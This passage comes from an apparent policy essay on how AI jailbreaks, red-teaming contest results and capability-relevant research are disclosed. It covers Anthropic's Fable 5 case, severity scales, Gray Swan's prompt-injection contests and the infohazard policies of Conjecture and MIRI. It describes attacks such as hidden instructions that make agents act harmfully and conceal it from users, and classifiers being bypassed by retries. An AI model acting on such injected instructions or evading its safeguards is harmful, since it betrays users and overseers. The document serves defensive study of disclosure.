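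The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic described the finding at the time as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

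Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report and told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report but, she said, was not paying her. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence with the company and could have checked the comparison with other models.

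Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past the safeguards without reaching anything very dangerous, and Anthropic says that Amazon's method reached only this margin. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one specific harmful ability, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of them.

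Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

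Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties for many companies, for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can send a report without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic was still inviting reports in late November.

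Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why this programme is so much more open than Anthropic's weapons-related bounty. Safety could also be a reason, since a software developer can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can protect the human body against a dangerous biological procedure in the same way. That would not justify forbidding people to mention a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed, however.

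### A scale for severity

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a four-criterion Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | the model speeds up even experts at a dangerous task | other available tools can do the same |
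| Breadth | the method works for many targets or kinds of attack | it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | it works at the first or second try | it takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | the method is already public | finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level set by the total but not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, if one of its outputs is dangerous enough by itself, or if attackers could combine it with other jailbreaks.

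Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given attackers a large capability gain. Finding it today would give them no gain because, as SecurityBrief UK explains, scanners and existing models can already find it.

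Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 under this rule, based on Anthropic's own tests. But Anthropic drafted the scale after arguing that the finding was minor, so that rating would not be independent confirmation. The rule is still sensible, and resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway. It also suggests a limit to how long secrecy is useful. If open-weight models catch up with the best models' hacking skills in four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a jailbreak that unlocks only those skills should become less severe over the same period.

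Including discoverability in the score gives researchers an unwelcome incentive to publish jailbreaks. Publication does make a jailbreak more dangerous, so it makes sense that it raises the score. But if a researcher reports a jailbreak privately, its score stays lower, and the company may treat the repair as less urgent. The draft also doesn't explain how a volunteer known only by a username could count as a "trusted reporter".

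### How complete the repair is

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these forms and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but cannot explain the jailbreak that produced it. Google does not acknowledge reports of unsafe answers and does not guarantee action on reports of illegal ones.

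Google is right that a repair is seldom complete. If a classifier blocks a known method 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who keeps trying has a 50% chance of getting through within 69 attempts and a 90% chance within 230, by the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps triggering its classifiers. Anthropic also says the few answers that get past its new classifier are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, a software patch normally removes the flaw it was written for, while a classifier has to keep recognising an attack that people can reword.

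An incomplete repair can still be quick and useful. Anthropic had its new classifier working within three weeks of Amazon's report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples, so a developer could learn a lot from one good report.

The value of a report also depends on how many other jailbreaks a model has. FAR.AI combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. It found none in the other two, despite several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Those two may still have jailbreaks that the tests didn't cover, but the gap shows that some developers could make their models much harder to jailbreak. Keeping one jailbreak secret or fixing it hardly slows attackers who have hundreds of others to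 choose from, but does far more to protect a well-defended model.

Coordination is harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Linux distributions can usually apply the same patch, but each AI company has to repair its own safeguards, and some will take longer than others or do nothing. If the volunteer waits for everyone, the embargo lasts until the slowest company is done. Keeping the jailbreak secret after a fix is easier than with the kernel, however, because outsiders can't read the change a company makes on its own servers and so can't work out the jailbreak from it, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag.

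Developers cannot fix a jailbreak in every copy of an open-weight model, because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A jailbreak also adds less danger to these models, because people with the weights can usually remove the safeguards themselves. When a jailbreak works on both open-weight and hosted models, the main reason to keep it private is to give the companies that host models time to act.

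### Flaws that get advance notice

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considers whether a flaw can be fixed when deciding whom to tell first. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, whose first version took effect in August 2026, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. The category includes universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses in safeguards against hacking or biological misuse.

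Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability before telling the public. It publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to extend the period while the developer makes a real effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw might transfer to other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers.

Transluce decides case by case whether to warn a model's developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, manipulation and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable notice period, and whether staying silent in the meantime would help or harm the public.

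A feasible fix matters because the embargo is meant to give the developer time to make it. If nobody knows how to stop a model from flattering its users, 60 days of secrecy is unlikely to produce a fix. Publishing immediately lets people choose a safer product and reveals little that would help a criminal. A dangerous jailbreak with no good fix is harder to classify, because it fails the test for a security vulnerability but could still help attackers. Anthropic's severity scale treats the lack of a quick fix as a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. Transluce handles such cases with an exception that lets it withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch.

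Transluce may also hold back some prompts that reveal a flaw, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or merely blocked the examples. It may decline to give advance notice to companies that offer no reasonable safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against researchers, which gives developers a reason to protect the people who test their models. However, Transluce sometimes signs NDAs to get privileged access, and these can override the policy.

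Other evaluators may adopt similar rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and under its requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. An open community could write such a policy too, but somebody would have to be responsible for contacting developers and deciding when the waiting period had ended.

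### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take on that work for everyone. In the meantime, they ask developers to limit their NDAs and let people who report jailbreaks also inform governments and other affected companies. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria, allow appeals, accept reports all year, and share data on jailbreaks with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it.

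The clearing house would take a report, check who sent it and grade it against a common scale. Outside specialists would judge whether outputs that looked dangerous really were. The clearing house would then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough for the companies to make a reasonable attempt at a fix. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the companies, and report how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each company took to fix them.

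CERT/CC has done much of this for software since 1988, and FLARE-AI can already send reports to CERT/CC. The volunteer would benefit most from having to explain the jailbreak only once. The published figures would also pressure companies that ignore reports, without revealing how any jailbreak works.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, want the clearing house to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report, while linux-distros accepts email from anybody and FLARE-AI requires no identification. Identity checks would help with payments and discourage leaks, but they would also keep some pseudonymous volunteers away. The clearing house could accept unpaid reports from anyone and check only people who want a bounty or access to other people's findings.

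It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports, but an organisation that grades findings and checks repairs would almost certainly need to store them. Companies would still have to cooperate, and if they paid for the bounties, the organisation would need safeguards to keep them from influencing grades and deadlines.

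### Holding back without a contract

For now, disclosure depends largely on what finders decide on their own. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting jailbreaks publicly, withheld a technique in July 2026. Barton-Cooper has also kept his prompt private, offering the full version only to affected developers and AI safety institutes. He found the prompt while building a safety research tool whose code he had planned to publish.

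People who voluntarily withhold the details of a jailbreak can still warn a second company, describe the problem in general terms, or set a deadline if a developer ignores them. An NDA could prohibit these actions.

Someone who keeps a jailbreak private cannot stop others from finding and publishing it, however. Pliny and Barton-Cooper had earlier arrived at similar jailbreaks independently, so silence from either of them could have protected the affected models for only a limited time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they blame this kind of disclosure on vendors that threaten finders with legal action or break promises to them. When Barton-Cooper reported the weakness he had found, some developers fixed it, while others kept releasing new models without addressing it.

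## Public red-teaming contests

Barton-Cooper had to track down each company and decide how much to tell it. Entrants in a public red-teaming contest avoid most of that work, because the organiser has the jailbreak as soon as they type it. Red teaming means attacking a system, usually with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from war games in which red stood for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*).

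Anyone may enter these contests. The organiser chooses the models and the targets, runs the website where people type their attacks, and records every attempt. It also awards the prizes and decides what to publish.

Open entry brings in people whom a company would be unlikely to hire as testers. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, opened its contest platform in September 2024. The best performer there was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* gives a more general reason for open entry: there are too many possible attacks for developers to think of them all.

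### What the organiser sees

The organiser's records include attacks that entrants never reported. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts in a Gray Swan contest in late 2025, but asked for a ruling on only 67,634. Gray Swan has the other attempts too. If the entrants had worked alone, they could have kept those attacks to themselves, posted them or sold them before anyone else knew.

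Complete records also make the evidence more reliable. At a 2024 contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, they prevented entrants from exaggerating a flaw by presenting only the answers in which the model had failed (McGregor, Ettinger et al., *To Err is AI*, 2024).

But an organiser can have a dangerous attack in its records without knowing it. Entrants in the late-2025 contest did not submit three quarters of their attempts. Nobody judged those attempts, and no team could read that many by hand.

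Entrants also keep what they have learned. One person in that contest wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and could still try the method on a public chatbot. The rules of an earlier contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, required entrants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended. This fixed-date embargo relies on entrants to keep their word.

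Gray Swan hides the names of the models so entrants don't favour or avoid a particular company. In the earlier contest, it could disqualify anyone who tried to identify the models. Entrants therefore had to rely on Gray Swan to warn the right developer.

### HackAPrompt's open dataset

The organizers of HackAPrompt, a contest held in 2023, published everything entrants submitted. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts to attack three models, two of them OpenAI's. Entrants competed alone or in teams of up to four for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges required them to make a model produce a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key, and they solved nine within a few days.

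Before the contest, the organisers told their 13 sponsors, including OpenAI, that they would release the data. They gave companies no early access. They argued that plenty of jailbreaks were already online, that the dataset contained nothing harmful, and that publishing it would alert developers to the problem and encourage companies to use language models more carefully.

The first argument was strong in 2023, when a reader could find working jailbreaks on a public website. The second is weaker. A harmless target phrase avoids most of the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard, because attackers could adapt the techniques to get dangerous information or malicious code, as Schulhoff and colleagues themselves explain.

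Schulhoff and colleagues also published without waiting for developers to repair the models. They doubted that a complete repair was possible, writing that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain". If they were right, a delay would have helped developers less than an embargo on a software flaw does. They also expected the prompts to become less reliable as companies updated their models, and the models in the contest are now long out of date.

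### From single prompts to written reports

DEF CON held a public contest in August 2023 with White House support. Eight developers supplied models, and 2,244 people sent the models over 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

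Entrants submitted 2,702 results for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that attempts to produce faulty mathematics succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. Getting a chatbot to break its own rules was harder. Much of this material could be published safely, because a chatbot's bad arithmetic is of little use to an attacker. Crouse's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) reports that the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus received the data that month. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarises the organisers' later report, which calls the dataset "semi-public".

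The 2024 event was more demanding. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote 200 reports. A flaw meant behaviour outside the model's documented purpose. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the documentation.

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that entrants had to show a pattern of failures across a representative set of examples, because any model fails sometimes. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

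One entrant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation seemed to allow this, so the panel changed it during the event to rule out legal advice. While reading reports, the panel also found that the organisers had set OLMo's safety filter more permissively than intended. When the filter caught a harmful request, it triggered an instruction to refuse, but the model could still answer.

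Changing the documentation was quick but left the model unchanged. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and its filter. AI Village had promised to publish all the data shortly after the conference, so publication did not depend on those repairs. A new version would not have fixed the copies of OLMo that people had already downloaded. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that disclosure also helps attackers, and did not settle what a developer should publish or when.

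### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan's contests mostly test AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in simulated settings such as a medical office. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. Entrants got every model to break its rules in every way the contest asked for.

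Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. They planned to release test cases but keep the leaderboard private because attackers could use a public collection. Developers could also train their models to resist exactly those attacks, which would raise their scores without making the models much safer. The paper still includes shortened examples of attacks that worked.

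Entrants could share their own attacks from early May 2025, whether or not the sponsors had fixed anything. Zou and colleagues also ran the benchmark on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Both broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 100 attempts.

The late-2025 contest focused on instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks were easier than they would be in practice, because entrants could see the whole conversation and Gray Swan asked companies to switch off any extra filters.

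Dziemian and colleagues published the software for running the tests but only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks, about 1%. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The full dataset went only to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

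| Contest | People | Attempts | What the organisers released or planned to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | over 2,800 | over 600,000 | all prompts |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | over 165,000 messages | "semi-public" dataset |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 written reports | all data |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | test cases, with a private leaderboard |
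| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 95 attacks and the testing software |

Gray Swan has since repeated the hidden-instruction contest several times. The latest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, ran in October and November 2026 and offered $300,000, the most so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind. Reflection had a stake in the contest as a sponsor and entrant, but the prize fund was certainly much larger than the $171,800 offered in spring 2025.

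The public platform now offers only models with safeguards. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without safeguards, but only in private contests for vetted people who have signed NDAs. It invites the best public entrants to join its paid testing work. An unknown volunteer can therefore earn access through contest results, much as a distribution earns a place on linux-distros through its public record of fixes.

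### Whether prizes reward the right thing

At DEF CON in 2024, the panel of a red-teaming contest initially refused to pay for single prompts. This frustrated entrants, so during the first day the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting examples and kept $500 for systematic flaws. Entrants then mass-produced jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. The small prize did persuade one security engineer to stay, and he or she learned how to demonstrate a general failure and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping a small reward but limiting how many people can claim it.

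Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest divided about three quarters of its prize money according to how many successes each entrant had. Its main leaderboards gave no extra credit for breaking the same model in the same way twice, but an entrant could still score repeatedly by using the same trick on many models and tasks. The contest had a stricter rule for the $10,000 set aside for cases where a model refused a harmless request. Each person's entries in that category had to be meaningfully different.

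An experiment with automated attack tools suggests that the variety of attacks used in training matters more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes how researchers trained copies of a small model to resist attacks from two tools, one of which had supplied 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. When the researchers tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on up to 19 and the other on up to 11. Chance could explain some of a gap that small, but training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four versions of the experiment.

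The researchers think the first tool had found a few tricks and kept rewording them, so they gave the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it hadn't used before. A contest could offer a similar reward. People may be more inventive than the tool, but Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

Majumdar and colleagues object more broadly to treating red teaming as a hunt for as many clever breaks as possible. They write that the exercise is merely "performative" unless somebody tracks each problem, fixes it and checks the fix. Contest organisers count successes carefully, but they can't make a developer repair anything. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That is some sign of progress, but Google may have made the improvement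 for reasons unrelated to the contest.

### How much the sponsors control

Sponsors pay for the prizes and supply many of the models, so they could influence what the public learns. At DEF CON in 2024, the people responsible for OLMo's safety decided which reports about OLMo deserved payment. Volunteers argued for the entrants, and AI Village had promised independent experts to help settle disputes. The spring 2025 contest separated the roles more clearly, with experts from AISI and its American counterpart setting the standards for the automated judges and hearing appeals.

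Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest and advised on its design, and Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.5, did best. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. Gray Swan also tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, so it presumably wants to stay on good terms with them.

That arrangement deserves some suspicion, but the paper includes results that sponsors might have preferred to hide. It ranks the models by name, and it reports that 51% of the attacks in the follow-up test worked on one of the models made by Amazon, which helped to design the scenarios. Entrants saw the models under random names, which made it harder for them to favour Anthropic. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on a model, but they cannot check the ranking independently without the attacks. Entrants in the spring 2025 contest did not have to stay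 silent indefinitely, unlike participants in the companies' weapons-related bounties.

### Choosing which attacks to publish

A public dataset of attacks helps attackers most if the attacks work on models worth attacking. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An organiser can therefore publish attacks that beat only weak models at less risk and withhold those that beat strong ones.

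Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that all worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models tested. To prevent misuse, they described their most widely effective attacks only in general terms. Researchers got some real examples to study, and the companies with closed models faced little additional danger, but people who run Qwen on their own machines had less protection.

The private sharing also has a gap, because each company automatically receives only the attacks that entrants used on its own models. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 go to Anthropic, but not automatically to other companies, whose models are more likely to be vulnerable to them. AISI and CAISI have the full dataset and could warn those companies.

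## Ideas that make AI systems more capable: EleutherAI, Conjecture and MIRI

A capability insight is much harder to handle than a jailbreak. The companies that sponsor red-teaming contests want to stop the attacks from working, but if a volunteer found a cheaper way to train a language model, they would welcome it because they could use it. Waiting 14 or 90 days doesn't make such a finding safer to publish, since there is nothing for a vendor to patch. The developers of the largest models are best able to use it, and many alignment researchers would like to slow those developers down.

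When alignment researchers find an idea that could make AI systems more capable, they are usually looking for something else. EleutherAI, Conjecture and MIRI have all had to decide what to do with such ideas. Anyone can join EleutherAI, while the other two can choose their staff.

### What EleutherAI held back

Connor Leahy decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. He later co-founded EleutherAI and then Conjecture, an alignment company. Shortly before Conjecture wrote its rules on dangerous information in 2022, he explained why they would be stricter than EleutherAI's.

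Leahy denied that EleutherAI had ever published everything. Its members weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each release, and he said they would not release a model that beat the state of the art or was larger than any before it. They also chose not to promote every interesting discovery. He thought they had done this remarkably well for a public group, but he admitted that they had some difficulties and that there are obvious limits to containing information in such an open place. He did not describe any particular leak or say which discoveries the group had kept quiet about, so outsiders can't judge how well its restraint worked.

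A rule about releasing models is easier to keep than one about sharing ideas, because a group can decide whether to release a model before uploading it. Ideas come up in conversation, and most conversations at EleutherAI are public, so an idea can get out before anyone has decided whether to share it.

Leahy wanted researchers to share information deliberately. If a project is private by default, its members have time to think about the consequences before publishing, which they can't undo. He expected the problem to come up often. Current models are less useful than they could be partly because they don't reliably do what people want, so he thought serious alignment work on them was almost certain to turn up ways of making them more capable.

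EleutherAI did not adopt Conjecture's approach and still works in the open. But it took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and the research team withheld one dataset.

### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of more capable AI, not information that is merely embarrassing. Code and techniques that train networks faster are presumed hazardous, as are theories that could lead to them. Staff also shouldn't reveal that they have used a published technique to speed up training, or even that they are interested in one. Doing so would create an attention hazard, because other developers might take a second look at the technique.

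When somebody proposed a project at Conjecture, the project's leader met with Leahy, the company's "infohazard coordinator". They discussed what information the project would involve, where it had already been written down, who knew about it and who should know. They then gave the project one of three labels. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal.

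| Label | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves to the next label |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | people named on a written list | every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | groups named in writing, such as another alignment organisation | every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | anyone | – |

Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more widely. Before telling someone new about a secret project, a member asks the project leader and then informs the other members, who can object. The coordinator settles disagreements and can veto a decision even if everyone else supports it. Conjecture prefers not to classify projects as private, because it is often unclear who belongs to a group and nobody can keep track of every conversation within it.

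A project can also become more secret. Whoever proposes this has to persuade the coordinator and usually the project leader, and everyone who already knows about the project goes on a list. Conjecture warns that such a change can attract attention, and it advises against trying to make public information private, including anything posted in EleutherAI's public chat channels.

The policy is based on the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. Even if each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would eventually leak.

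But requiring everyone's agreement to publish reverses the curse, because one mistaken member can block a harmless release. If each of five members has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that somebody blocks the release is 41%. Conjecture seems to have accepted this, since it describes the policy as leaning conservative.

Conjecture immediately fires anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including senior managers. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and has to explain the decision to the people who knew the secret. If Leahy himself were the suspect, the next person in a line of succession would decide, perhaps with outside help. Conjecture treats accidental leaks leniently and wants staff to report them quickly. Someone who lets a secret slip in conversation should speak to the coordinator before warning the listeners, because the warning could reveal how important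 the remark was.

The policy also covers how secrecy affects staff. Most of Conjecture's employees socialised mainly with colleagues, and someone who can't talk about work may become isolated and more likely to leak. Two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

Conjecture's policy tells staff to admit that they are keeping secrets if asked directly, but its list of best practices says it is usually safer to avoid implying that any exist. The policy is meant to prevent accidents, not to stop spies. Its penalties depend on having employees who sign NDAs, although Conjecture also hoped that people in a small field would fear for their reputations. Both deterrents are weaker for a volunteer who uses a pseudonym, because the volunteer has no job to lose and can change the pseudonym.

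Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but the version on its website still has its original date of July 2022. In the policy, Conjecture suggests four well-known alignment researchers as outside reviewers but does not confirm that any of them had agreed.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI had gone further in November 2018, when its *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

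Nate Soares, who set out the reasons, argued that nobody could tell whether MIRI's ideas were dangerous, and used two pieces of mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number in a calculation. It shows how large the error could be but doesn't make computers faster, so a group that discovered something similar for AI could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory of how to build AI that people can direct might resemble either one, and it could take five or ten years to find out which. Soares added that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close, because there is less time for anyone to use the theory to make AI more capable.

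Soares also thought the worry was damaging the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea and check whether it was safe before telling anyone else. Soares acknowledged that some of their fears looked "paranoid or silly" afterwards, but he still preferred to leave the discussion of safety until later.

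MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Explaining half-finished ideas takes time, and few outsiders seemed to want them. MIRI also had enough money by then to risk losing some donors.

MIRI listed the drawbacks in advance. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback from visitors and show donors that the work was worth funding. Outside researchers would no longer be able to build on its insights as they appeared.

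Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main private project had "largely failed". Its researchers had been looking for a new basis for building AI systems without today's standard training methods. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their priority. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left. Most of MIRI's other research remained private by default.

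Ambitious research often fails in public too, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But outside critics might have noticed a flaw in the theory sooner, and Soares might have had a better idea of what went wrong. Other researchers can't learn from the failure if they don't know what MIRI tried. And because the project never succeeded, nobody found out whether its results would have been dangerous.

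An employee giving a personal view in *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that many ideas from MIRI's older work on the theory of agents, much of which it had published, had become basic to wider discussion of the subject. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This comparison is weak evidence about secrecy because the two programmes differed in more than openness, but it does show that published work can stay useful after an organisation moves on.

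In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without a halt to AI development. It still does some research.

### Who gains from published interpretability

The argument over publishing has mostly been about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out the case on each side and asked other researchers for their opinions.

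They saw three ways such work could make AI more capable. A finding might directly improve a model, though they knew of no case in which trying to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. Interpretability tools might help developers test changes faster. A finding might also inspire other people's research, and they had two examples of this.

*Interpretability externalities case study* describes one example, H3, a language model design from December 2022. In most language models, a mechanism called attention compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. With H3, the computation only slightly more than doubles. H3's designers said they had drawn on Anthropic's research into induction heads, the parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. The designers of Hyena, a later model that built on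 H3, cited the same research.

In the discussion below the case study, one of the people behind the earlier post replied that they knew of earlier ideas that researchers had credited to interpretability, but of none that had lasted in the best models. They didn't find this entirely reassuring, since a single idea that did last could have a very large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers better evidence that interpretability can help developers. Researchers across the field have studied odd features of attention, such as words that attract far more of it than they seem to warrant, and this has led to many fundamental improvements. Much of that analysis was informal, but it involved looking inside models to see how they worked.

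Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had contributed little to capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to contribute much to anything. A researcher who gave only the name Lucius agreed. He thought that understanding a model well enough to align it would probably also show how to build a better one, and that it could take years to learn which insights help more with alignment and which help more with capabilities. If so, a good safety record so far is only weak evidence that the next important result will be safe.

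People on both sides of the debate over publishing pointed out that far more researchers work on capabilities than on alignment. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw this as a reason to publish, since a new result adds a lot to a small field and very little to a large one. Others saw it as a reason not to, because most readers of a popular paper will want to improve models. Both could be right about different results. A developer who already has ten ways to make training cheaper gains little from an eleventh, while alignment researchers may have no working method for some problems. But a general finding about how networks learn is useful to both groups, and the larger one will probably exploit it first.

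A wide readership can also change what people work on. An academic at the University of Melbourne wrote that colleagues were already publishing many papers on improving AI, and would switch to interpretability if it seemed interesting or prestigious. The academic expected them to favour interpretability topics that also help improve AI, but still considered that an improvement.

Keeping research within a trusted circle avoids some of these problems. Soares wanted a large interpretability community whose members would share everything with each other and nothing with outsiders, and would promise not to use the results to build more capable AI. James Payor, who thought Anthropic's research on language models was excellent but harmful to publish, favoured something similar. When another commenter asked how this would work across several organisations, Payor could only suggest keeping results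 within one research group, and he had no answer for independent researchers. He wondered about a website where authors choose their readers, perhaps with a legal agreement not to use the work to make AI more capable.

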